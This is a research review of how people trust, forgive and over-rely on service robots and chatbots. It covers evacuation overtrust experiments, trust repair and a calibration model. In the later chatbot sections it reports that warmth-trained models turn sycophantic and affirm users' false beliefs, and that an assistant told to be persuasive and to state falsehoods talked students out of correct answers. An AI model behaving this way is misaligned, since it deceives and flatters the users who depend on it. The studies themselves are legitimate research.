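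Three further experiments, with 205, 189 and 212 people, tested repairs after slow and inattentive service. In the first two, participants watched an animation of a hotel check-in or a restaurant, and the robot either did or didn't apologise or explain that there had been a power cut. In the third, they read about a hotel robot that had already apologised, and a human employee either apologised as well or simply welcomed them. Each cell below gives the result without the repair, then with it:

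| Repair and measure | Humanoid robot | Machine-like robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's apology: satisfaction | 3.58 → 4.51 | 3.83 → 3.69 |
| Robot's explanation: satisfaction | 3.59 → 5.04 | 4.38 → 4.46 |
| Robot's explanation: would return | 58% → 85% | 83% → 78% |
| Employee's added apology: satisfaction | 4.00 → 4.27 | 3.42 → 4.61 |

Apologies and explanations worked for the humanoid but made no significant difference for the machine-like robot, which needed a human to apologise for it. In the restaurant, though, the human shape may also have made an explanation more necessary. Without one, 58% of people would have returned after the humanoid's slow service, compared with 83% after the same service from the machine-like robot. The explanation mostly raised the humanoid's figure to the level the machine-like robot had without one.

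These results measure satisfaction and perceived warmth among customers who imagined or watched the service. A guest may appreciate an apology and still expect the next check-in to be slow. Asking customers whether they would return is closer to measuring reliance, but it only records what they said they would do.

The explanation also differs from the apology because it gives a cause for the delay. If there really was a power cut, the customer has good reason to expect faster service next time, but if the robot is always slow, the same explanation would encourage overtrust. An apology gives no evidence of how well the robot will work in future, so it doesn't justify expecting better service.

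Attempts to repair trust work less well when a robot keeps failing. In *Three strikes and you are out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, and denials did worst. *WSM-Aware HRI* reviews the research and reports the same pattern, adding that trust falls more sharply after a broken promise than after a failure that follows a simpler repair. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal also warn that promises may backfire when failures repeat. They list an explanation combined with an apology among the most effective repairs.

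People who discount a robot's fourth apology are calibrating their trust well, because a robot that has failed repeatedly will probably fail again. If every attempt to repair trust fully restored it, users' trust would match the robot's reliability less closely. The broken promises suggest that people treat what a robot says as a prediction, and trust the robot less when the prediction is wrong.

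Completing the task may often be the best way to repair trust. In Violette and colleagues' experiment, some participants watched a video in which the robot failed and then succeeded. Their scores rose by 0.23 to 1.93 points, depending on the failure, compared with 1.31 for people who saw it succeed straight away. The differences between these groups weren't significant, even though the robot didn't apologise or explain anything. A shop robot that mishears a question could likewise ask the customer to repeat it and then answer correctly, if the customer hasn't left.

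### When people forgive a robot

Some failures don't make people think less of a robot. In *To Err Is Robot* (2017), Mirnig and colleagues had a small humanoid called Nao ask people questions and give them Lego building tasks. The researchers programmed it to make mistakes with only some participants. Those participants noticed the mistakes, and laughter was a typical reaction. They liked the robot significantly more than the other participants did, and didn't rate it as significantly less intelligent.

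This result shows how much people liked the robot, not how much they trusted it, and nothing important depended on the Lego task. The same people might have found a mistake less funny if it had lost them a hotel booking. The effect may also wear off within a week of daily use, because a funny mistake is funniest the first time.

Signs of weakness can also attract attention. In the Osaka mall, Okafuji and colleagues compared a Sota that greeted people, one that danced and one that muttered "I'm in trouble. What should I do?" The troubled robot made more people stop and kept them longer, and it also did better than four human advertisers. But it was only pretending to be in trouble, and the people who stopped weren't relying on it for anything. A real breakdown might also attract a crowd, and counting how many people stopped would make that failure look like a success.

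In *Almost human*, De Visser and colleagues (2016) gave participants advice from a computer, an animated character or a human, and made the advice gradually worse. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, especially when participants were more uncertain. This may be because people expect a computer to be right every time, so its first error surprises them, whereas they already know that humans make mistakes. Human-like attempts at trust repair largely removed the difference.

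Trust that survives an occasional mistake is useful when the adviser is good, but in this experiment the advice was getting worse, so people who kept trusting it became less well calibrated. A business might welcome a robot that keeps customers' trust through a period of poor performance, but the customers would be following worse advice.

The finding that human-like advisers keep trust longer seems to conflict with Choi and colleagues' result that inattentive humanoids disappointed people more. The kind of failure may explain the difference. De Visser and colleagues' participants received wrong advice, which can be hard to recognise when you are unsure of the answer. Inattentiveness is obvious, and people expect a human-like robot to be good at paying attention. Choi and colleagues found no significant penalty for the human shape when the failure was a wrong order, which is closer to wrong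 advice.

In the Drexel University experiment, people were if anything harder on Pepper for its errors when it used social gestures. That result fits this explanation less well, but gestures are only one part of seeming human.

The stakes of a failure also affect how people judge it. *From cafés to clinics* found that people judged human-like robots more harshly for failures in healthcare than in food service, while machine-like robots got similar ratings in both. The effect appeared only among people with a low or medium tendency to anthropomorphise.

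A robot that customers forgive may still compare badly with a person. *To err is human* (2021) reports four experiments in which customers reacted more negatively to a failure by a self-service machine than to one by an employee, because the machine made them angrier. Empathy softened their reaction to the employee but not to the machine. A humanoid robot probably falls somewhere between the two, and this may change during a single visit. A guest may see it as a member of staff when it greets them, but as a faulty machine after it has misheard the same question three times.

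## Why people follow robots they have seen fail

Customers can stop using a shop robot they no longer trust, but in several experiments people kept following a robot's instructions after watching it make mistakes. In the best-known example, a mock fire at Georgia Tech, people followed a robot that had led them the wrong way a few minutes earlier.

### The mock fire

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues expected that people would not follow a robot in an emergency if it had guided them badly before. They paid participants, most of them students, $10 to follow a robot to a conference room and read a magazine article. The researchers told them the study also tested how well the robot guided people, but didn't mention a fire. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side.

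The robot led 13 participants straight to the room and another 13 by a roundabout route, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that on the roundabout route, the robot went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before it reached the right one.

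The researchers then closed the door and filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, lit with red LEDs, in the smoke. Its white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs. All 26 participants followed the robot.

That figure leaves out a few people. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that 30 people took part, the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and another two stayed in the conference room. Counting the two who stayed, 26 of 28 people (93%) followed the robot.

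The team then tried harder to discourage people from following the robot, in three variants with five or six participants each. In some of these tests the robot stopped moving on the way to the room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. In others it pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture in the way and no visible exit. Across all versions, 37 of 42 people followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit, according to Robinette in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016). So 11 of the 16 people in the variants still followed. The researchers found that only mistakes during the emergency discouraged people from following, and even then some headed for the dark room.

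It is less clear that the original 26 made a mistake. The robot pointed them to a real exit, and the smoke was in the hallway they had entered through. Wagner notes in his slides that people tend to leave by the door they entered, and that crowding at exits can kill, as in the 2003 Station nightclub fire, in which 100 people died. A guide may therefore be right to send people to a different exit. Only the people who headed for the dark room clearly relied too much on the robot.

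Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment exactly, but Wagner's group has run a similar one. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm during a study with 112 unsuspecting people, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed it. The study compared individuals with groups, and one type of robot with another, but did not compare robots that had guided people well with robots that had guided them badly. It therefore supports the finding that most people follow the robot, but not the claim that earlier failures make no difference.

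Results from outside the group are scarce and much less dramatic. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) mentions only one other evacuation experiment with a physical robot, in which about 12% of evacuees followed it. The 2016 result is still influential, though. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites it as one reason robots should keep out of people's way in an emergency rather than try to lead them.

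### A faulty home robot and a locked dormitory

People also carry out a faulty robot's requests when there is no emergency. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had participants meet a home companion robot that either worked correctly or navigated poorly and gave wrong responses. The robot then asked them to do odd things, such as throw away private letters or pour orange juice on a plant. Participants noticed the faults and rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy, but they complied with it about as often as with the working one. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) reports that 27 of the 40 participants poured the juice.

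Pouring juice on a plant is weak evidence of trust, because the participants weren't relying on the robot for anything. They could have thought the request was nonsense and still carried it out, since it was presumably not their plant. They were also less willing to do things that couldn't be undone, which suggests they considered the consequences.

Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, tested people who didn't know they were in a study. They put a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories, where it asked passers-by to let it in or out. Sometimes it carried a box of cookies and said it was making a delivery for a food company, which the researchers had invented. Signs at the doors told residents not to let strangers in, and less than a week earlier students had received an email warning about thieves who got in this way. The number of times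 people helped the robot was as follows:

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot, asking to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot, asking to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Cookie robot, asking to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, but holding a door open is also an ordinary favour. They mention a report that undercover agents succeeded in 71 of 75 attempts to get into restricted areas of airports by following employees, so people may be no more careless with robots than with each other. The robot also hadn't failed beforehand, so the study is evidence about whether people comply with an unfamiliar robot, not one they have seen fail.

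In 15 of the study's 72 trials, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. However, the interviewers asked people who had helped what concerns they had, and asked people who had refused why they refused. The first question was more likely to bring up a bomb, which could have produced some of this pattern. The link between mentioning a bomb and helping was also not statistically significant.

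### Reasons people gave for trying again

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) gives the most detailed evidence on why people return to a robot that has failed. Online participants had to find the exit of a virtual maze twice and could choose each time whether to use a guide robot. In one version, 106 people could lose a $1 bonus by being slow. In the other, 129 people had 60 seconds to "survive" a simulated emergency. In each version, the robot gave bad guidance to 60 people who used it in the first round, either taking a very indirect route or stopping at a spot with no exit.

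Many of them chose the robot again. The paper's summary of their comments, which leaves some out, gives these reasons:

| Reason for using the robot again | Money at stake | Simulated emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 15 | 13 |
| Better than searching alone | 9 | 8 |
| Expected it to do better this time | 6 | 6 |
| Didn't realise it had done badly | 6 | 2 |
| It moved quickly | 0 | 2 |

Curiosity came first in both versions, and it has little to do with trust. It is probably a weaker motive in a smoke-filled building, but it could easily affect people who meet a robot in a shop.

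Some people hadn't noticed the failure. In pilot tests, the team tried a robot that searched the whole maze except where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. The team dropped that design because the failure was too hard to recognise.

### Testing the explanations

The Georgia Tech researchers suggested that the robot in the mock fire had become an "authority figure". This has some support, since several participants said that the lit-up sign made the robot seem more legitimate. The dormitory study is also consistent with it, as the share of individuals who let the robot in rose from 19% to 76% when it appeared to have a job. But none of Salem and colleagues' participants gave the robot's authority as a reason for complying. The label "Emergency Guide Robot" also gives people some reason to think the robot knows the way out, so following it isn't blind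 obedience. Researchers could test this by repeating the mock fire without the sign.

Time pressure can't be a general explanation, because nobody had to hurry to pour juice on a plant or open a dormitory door. In the mock fire, it may have contributed by leaving people less time to look around. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in real danger may increase overtrust, partly because people hand responsibility to the robot. But participants gave the mock fire low scores for realism, so many of them may not have felt in danger, although their answers on a confusion scale did change.

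If the participants thought the fire was staged, they may have trusted the experimenters to keep them safe, or assumed that following the robot was part of the study. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers raised this possibility. Washburn and colleagues add that volunteering for a study is a small act of compliance, and that people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. This could explain the results of the mock fire and the home robot study, but not the dormitory study, whose participants hadn't agreed to anything before the robot spoke to them.

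Washburn and colleagues ran their own test in a university library, where students agreed to follow a delivery robot. When it stopped at an emergency exit for a minute, nobody opened the door. But the robot only beeped, and the students weren't sure what they were supposed to do, so this is weak evidence that volunteers won't do everything a robot prompts them to do. When the robot nudged the door instead, all three people who saw this thought it was malfunctioning.

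Politeness may explain why people poured the juice or held the door, but it is unlikely to explain why they walked through smoke. Even at the dormitory, it can't explain why groups let the plain robot in far more often than individuals did. People in groups may have felt safer or enjoyed the encounter more. One person helped the cookie robot only to share the video on Snapchat, and a member of one group that let the plain robot in also kicked it.

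Some people may think the fault has been fixed. In the mazes, 12 people said they expected the robot to do better the second time. Someone who heard that the guide had broken down and then saw it lit up and pointing could also reasonably assume it was working again. Wagner's slides describe virtual evacuations in which the robot said things like "I had trouble seeing the room, but I fixed my camera", and such messages could restore trust if they came at the right time. The robot in the mock fire didn't say it had been repaired, though, so participants would have had to assume it.

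They may also have thought the earlier mistake wasn't serious, since the robot had wandered but still reached the conference room. *The impact of peoples personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, which used an interactive storyboard about a home robot, found that the size of an error was related to the loss of trust.

The best explanation for the mock fire is probably that participants saw no other way out, so a guide with a poor record was still better than none. Washburn and colleagues report that only about a third of participants noticed the doorway they had come in by, and according to Wagner's slides, few noticed the exit sign because they were focused on the robot. In the library, about half of participants noticed an emergency exit just outside their field of view, and none did when the robot talked. These groups were very small, but the result suggests that a robot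 can make people less likely to see alternatives.

People may follow a robot even when they can see an alternative. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation in which a robot pointed one way while a crowd went another. Participants were more likely to follow the robot if it gave an explanation, even an uninformative one. They may have assumed that a robot that gave an explanation knew something the crowd didn't.

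### Stated trust and compliance

The maze experiments measured both what people said about the robot and whether they used it again. These are the results for the second round, among people who had used the robot in the first:

| | Money at stake | Simulated emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Used it again after good guidance | 83% | 97% |
| Used it again after bad guidance | 70% | 50% |
| Said they trusted it after good guidance | 80% | 90% |
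| Said they trusted it after bad guidance | 40% | 35% |

When money was at stake, bad guidance halved the share of people who said they trusted the robot, but had no significant effect on the share who used it again. Of the 42 people who used it again after bad guidance, 20 didn't say they trusted it. Part of this gap comes from the wording of the question, which let people answer that trust wasn't involved in their decision. Someone who used the robot again out of curiosity could truthfully choose that answer, and the researchers wouldn't count them as trusting it.

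People who said they trusted the robot were still more likely to use it. In the second round, this correlation was stronger in the emergency (0.75) than with money at stake (0.42). At the dormitory, people with more trust in autonomous systems in general were also more likely to help (0.38).

In the mazes, fewer people went back to a bad robot in the emergency than when money was at stake, so danger doesn't necessarily make people comply. Participants in the emergency had read that about half of people survived without a robot and that people with a bad guide usually didn't, so searching alone was the obvious choice once the robot had failed. Participants in the mock fire received no such odds, and most hadn't noticed the other door.

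Whether someone should follow a robot they have seen fail depends on how reliable their alternative is. Suppose they at first think the robot's directions are right 90% of the time, and lower this to 60% after seeing it fail. If their own guess would be right 50% of the time, they should still follow the robot. If they remember the way they came in and are 95% sure of it, they shouldn't have followed the robot even before it failed. In both cases their trust has fallen by 30 percentage points, but their best choice hasn't changed. Raising the stakes doesn't change it either, because being right becomes more valuable whichever source they follow.

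High stakes give people a reason to look for a better source of guidance, but fear and haste may stop them from finding one. This could explain why people became more selective in a simulated emergency at a computer, but apparently not when a smoke alarm went off in a real building. This remains a guess because the two experiments differ in many other ways, including the robot, the building and the presence of experimenters.

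The same reasoning explains how compliance can stay high after a failure even though trust usually falls. People who follow a robot after it has failed may trust it less than before, but still more than any alternative they have. After the mock fire, participants said that they trusted the robot, but they had already followed it and may partly have been justifying their choice.

### Following a robot in a shop or hotel

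Wagner warns in a 2021 review that people may not behave the same way in emergencies as in everyday service. Customers are usually relaxed and have time to judge how well a robot is doing, whereas people in an evacuation are often tense, confused and easily led.

Customers in a shop can decide whether to ask a robot anything, but the researchers had told participants in the mock fire to follow the robot to the room. Customers often have other sources of help, and they use them. Guests at Henn na Hotel phoned the staff, and most people who needed directions at the Finnish city office asked a person. These cases offer little evidence that people keep returning to a bad robot.

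Customers who have already asked the robot are more like the people in the smoke. They asked because they didn't know where the beer was, so they can't easily tell whether the answer is right. Suppose the robot's directions are right 60% of the time, a wrong answer wastes two minutes, and finding a member of staff takes three. Customers who go straight to the staff always lose three minutes. Those who try the robot first lose two on average, because 40% of the time they waste two minutes and then spend three finding help. So it makes sense to follow the robot even though it is often wrong, unless a member of staff is nearby.

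Small failures in public may not even lower people's stated trust. For *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), researchers staged objects that a street robot had trouble recognising, and interviewed passers-by who got involved. Ten said they trusted the robot more afterwards, and one said they trusted it less. One participant thought it showed "the ability of independent thinking". But these people were helping the robot, not relying on it, so its confusion didn't inconvenience them. A shopper whom a robot has sent to the wrong aisle might be less forgiving.

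The dormitory results are more directly relevant to businesses, because the cookie box made people more cooperative without any evidence that the robot was reliable. A shop uniform or a bank's staff card might do the same. This matters little when a robot recommends bread, but Mizuho wanted Pepper to recommend financial products. Bank customers can walk away as easily as shoppers, but they have more to lose from bad advice and may take years to discover that it was bad.

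## How users come to trust conversational assistants too much or too little

People often ask conversational assistants about things they don't know, so, like bank customers who get bad advice from a robot, they may never learn whether the answer was right. Customers could often see shop robots fail, but an assistant states invented facts as fluently as true ones. Its users can therefore keep trusting it too much. They can also trust it too little if they remember mistakes that newer models no longer make.

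### Fluent text as a cue

Customers guessed what Pepper could do from its face, voice and gestures. Most assistants have no face, but a clear, detailed answer suggests that its writer understands the subject. This is a fair guess about a person, since it is hard to explain something well without understanding it, but a language model can write a clear explanation of a wrong answer.

People also generalise from one of an assistant's abilities to others, as they do with robots. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* describes research on this by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan.

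In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge an answer's accuracy from its wording. They showed 122 people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Ordinary users don't see these probabilities.

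On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, people rated the right one higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% of the time. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful that wasn't conveyed in their explanations.

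People may overestimate assistants' accuracy less in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions so that the models' confidence varied widely, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right. Someone who expected an assistant to do as well as it does on everyday questions would look overconfident in this study. The choice of questions is less likely to explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because that ability doesn't depend on how many answers were right overall.

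In another experiment with 179 people, longer explanations made participants more confident in an answer but no better at telling whether it was right. Length is therefore a misleading cue, like a staff card around a robot's neck.

In one of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 420 students answered two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. An assistant then disputed a correct answer that the student was, on average, 95% sure of. Students who chatted with the assistant switched to the wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 17% for those who saw only a message stating that the wrong answer was correct.

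Both groups knew or could guess that the advice came from a machine, so most of the difference probably comes from the conversation. But the researchers instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to give false information. An assistant that makes a mistake without such instructions might back down more easily when a user objects.

Making an assistant seem more human doesn't always increase trust. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, made a chatbot more human-like and tested it in several countries. People in every country anthropomorphised it more, but their trust and engagement didn't increase everywhere, and some design choices that raised trust in one country could lower it in another. This is also a reason to be cautious about the robot studies, since many come from a single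 country.

### Warm assistants make more mistakes

Making a language model friendlier can change its answers, whereas giving a robot a friendly face doesn't change the accuracy of its directions. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the replies in real conversations to be warmer and further trained five models, including GPT-4o, on these conversations. They asked the original and warm versions the same factual and medical questions, sometimes adding a remark about the user's feelings or beliefs.

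The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The warm versions made more errors, especially when users were sad or mistaken:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

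The extra training alone doesn't explain this. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise replies instead, their error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that ran only those tests could miss the problem.

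Most language models will confirm that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer one may call it "an interesting response", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). A user who already believed the hoax would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

Businesses can also make a chatbot friendly just by instructing it to be. An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports that doing this with two models had effects similar to those of training, but smaller and less consistent.

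These experiments tested models rather than users. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes an experiment in which 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot whose first answer was right half the time. The chatbot had a neutral version and a warm version. Both gave the same answers, but the warm one opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional language. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one.

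Both chatbots gave the same content, so the warmer style caused this extra overreliance. Even the neutral chatbot scored 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, and the warm one scored 5.7, so the experiment compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that warmth can make a chatbot less reliable and make people more likely to accept wrong answers, though nobody has yet shown both effects with the same model.

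### Four weeks of use

Robots attracted crowds that soon lost interest. Chatbots have no passers-by to attract, so researchers look for a novelty effect in how users' feelings and behavior change over weeks of use.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned them to different versions of a chatbot and different kinds of conversation, and measured outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. The assigned conditions made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whichever condition they were in, and those who trusted it more tended to depend on it more.

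We can't tell from the study whether heavy use caused the worse outcomes, since lonely people may also turn to a chatbot more. The link between trust and dependence has the same problem. The study also didn't measure whether people's trust matched the accuracy of the chatbot's answers, so it is weak evidence about calibration. It is still a good reason not to assume that a human-like voice must be what makes people dependent.

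*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports trials in which 3,534 people used assistants that researchers had adjusted to seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over four weeks with a relationship-seeking assistant, how much people liked it and how much they wanted to keep using it diverged. They also came to see it as relatively more like a friend than a tool, but using it had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

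Customers tired of the coffee robots' conversation but still wanted the coffee. With a relationship-seeking assistant, the conversation is the product, and people may keep wanting it even after they come to enjoy it less. Continued use is therefore poor evidence that users are satisfied, and even weaker evidence that their trust is well founded.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics experts came to trust an AI system over time while knowing that it made mistakes. The system's transparency and consistency mattered to them, as well as its performance. Logistics experts can presumably see whether a delivery plan worked, but many people who ask a chatbot for advice can't tell whether the advice was good.

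### Errors that users don't notice

Detectability is the share of a system's errors that its user notices. It is high when a robot sends a shopper looking for beer to the wrong aisle, because the shopper won't find it there, or when an assistant writes a program that won't run. It is low when an assistant gives the wrong date for a battle to someone who never looks it up.

We can add detectability to the earlier model of trust, in which a success closes a share a of the gap to complete trust and a failure removes a share b of current trust. Let d be detectability, and suppose that users count errors they don't notice as successes. If the system's reliability is p, the share of uses that look like failures is (1 − p)d, and the share that look like successes is

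s = 1 − (1 − p)d.

Trust then settles at

T* = sa / (sa + (1 − p)db).

Suppose that a robot and an assistant are both right 70% of the time, and that a is 0.1 and b is 0.4 as before. The user notices every one of the robot's errors, so trust settles at 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.12), or 0.37. The user notices only one in five of the assistant's errors, so 6% of its answers look wrong and trust settles at 0.094 / (0.094 + 0.024), or 0.80. The user therefore undertrusts the robot by 33 percentage points and overtrusts the assistant by 10, although the two are equally reliable.

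This is an illustration with invented numbers. The results depend on how heavily failures count, and the recognition-memory experiment by Yang and colleagues suggested that b is at most about twice a. These are the settling levels for both assumptions, when true reliability is 70%:

| | Every error noticed | One in three noticed | One in five noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures count four times as much (b = 0.4) | 37% | 69% | 80% |
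| Failures count twice as much (b = 0.2) | 54% | 82% | 89% |

In the top row, the user who notices a third of the errors is almost perfectly calibrated, but only by luck. They judge those errors harshly, which makes up for the ones they miss.

The other experiments by Jones and colleagues come close to testing the model. An assistant discussed four questions with each student and was right every time, half the time or never. It then argued against the student's answer to a fifth question. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others never did. These are the shares who adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question:

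| Student's first answer to the fifth question | Assistant's earlier record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Unsure | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Confident and right | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Confident and right | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students relied less on an assistant that had been wrong when they got feedback. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. The difference between 38% and 48% in the last column isn't statistically significant.

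Feedback also had a drawback. On the fifth question, the assistant was always wrong when the student was confident and right, so the 67% who followed it gave up a correct answer. Trusting it was reasonable after four good answers out of four, but the result shows that even well-founded trust leaves people exposed to the next error.

One comparison in the table counts against the model. Among confident students, 67% followed an always-correct assistant when they received feedback, but only 38% did without it. The model predicts equal trust in both cases because the assistant succeeds every time. Confirmed successes seem to have built more trust than unconfirmed ones.

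Suppose an answer the user can't confirm raises trust only half as much. With b at 0.4 and one error in five noticed, trust in the assistant settles at 66%, which is far above the robot's 37% but just below the assistant's true reliability. With b at 0.2, it settles at 80%, and users again trust the assistant too much. The model therefore gives good reason to expect users to trust a system more when its errors are harder to see, but weaker reason to expect them to trust it too much.

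Researchers could test this model by giving two groups an assistant that is right 70% of the time, telling one group about every error and the other about one in five errors, and asking both to estimate its accuracy over 100 questions. If the second group's estimates were no higher than the first's, the model would be wrong. If they were higher but still below 70%, the model would be right about the direction of the effect but wrong about overtrust.

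Users may trust an assistant too much from the start. Jones and colleagues found that students relied heavily on assistants from the first conversation, and that this reliance fell only with evidence of mistakes. They had expected students to start out wary and gain trust in good assistants. In their fourth experiment, with participants recruited online, an assistant persuaded 83% of those it disagreed with on the first question, while a human adviser persuaded 50%. Users who begin with a lot of trust and rarely see errors can stay overconfident even if they never count a wrong answer as a success.

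How well users notice an assistant's errors also depends on what they know, and they are worst at it on the subjects where they most need help. On questions that students had answered confidently, and without feedback, the assistant persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. On questions they were unsure about, in the experiment with feedback, it persuaded them 76% of the time when it argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood.

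An older experiment tested how people respond when they see every error. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people judge 60 answers from a simulated AI system, each shown with a confidence score. Participants decided whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned whether they were correct. For some participants, five answers in a row after the tenth question were wrong despite high confidence scores.

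After these five errors, people bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that hadn't seen them. In a follow-up experiment, people who had seen five confident errors were still betting 5.3 cents after another 25 questions, while those who had seen none bet 6.8. The model predicts that more than 99% of the difference would have disappeared by then, so it greatly overestimates how quickly bets recover after a run of confident errors. However, people were betting on their own judgement of each answer, so they may have bet less because they no longer knew how to read the confidence scores.

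The same study found that people also bet less than the comparison group after the system gave correct answers with low confidence scores. The drop was smaller than after confident errors, but earnings were almost as low, at 4.2 cents per question compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 when neither occurred.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Many people know that assistants make mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. In the survey, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% considered its results very trustworthy. Of those who answered a question about checking, about 75% said they checked its output at least some of the time.

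Someone who reports checking answers "at least some of the time" could be checking one in 50. Suppose a person checks a quarter of an assistant's answers, catches 80% of the errors in those, and notices no others. That person truthfully reports checking, but notices only a fifth of all the errors. The survey is good evidence of general awareness, but it doesn't measure how many wrong answers people accept.

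Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to log the pages participants visited. Participants could check the chatbot's answers with a web search button, other websites or other chatbots, but overreliance and underreliance both persisted. Some people checked regardless of the question because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot, and others never saw a need to check. Whether people checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself.

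People who consulted another AI source were more likely to answer correctly, but those who searched the web were not. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, and took the wrong options from misleading search results. A web search would probably still work well for checking something like a shop's opening hours.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) examined how overreliance happens during a task by planting plausible errors in a model's answers. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which summarises the study, 77 people used the model for a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan. Those who accepted more errors often copied whole paragraphs and did not read the task carefully at the start. Some hesitated over an error and accepted it anyway. An account of overreliance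 that sorts errors only into noticed and unnoticed therefore leaves out mistakes that users half-notice but don't act on.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant on reasoning problems. Accurate advice improved their performance, but people given faulty advice did worse than people without an assistant. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", but didn't test whether human-like features cause it.

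People can lose accuracy by rejecting an assistant's answers. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. Their doubts had some basis, since the model did worse on these questions than on the rest, but they would still have done slightly better by following it. To benefit from their doubts, they would have needed a more accurate source than their own guesses.

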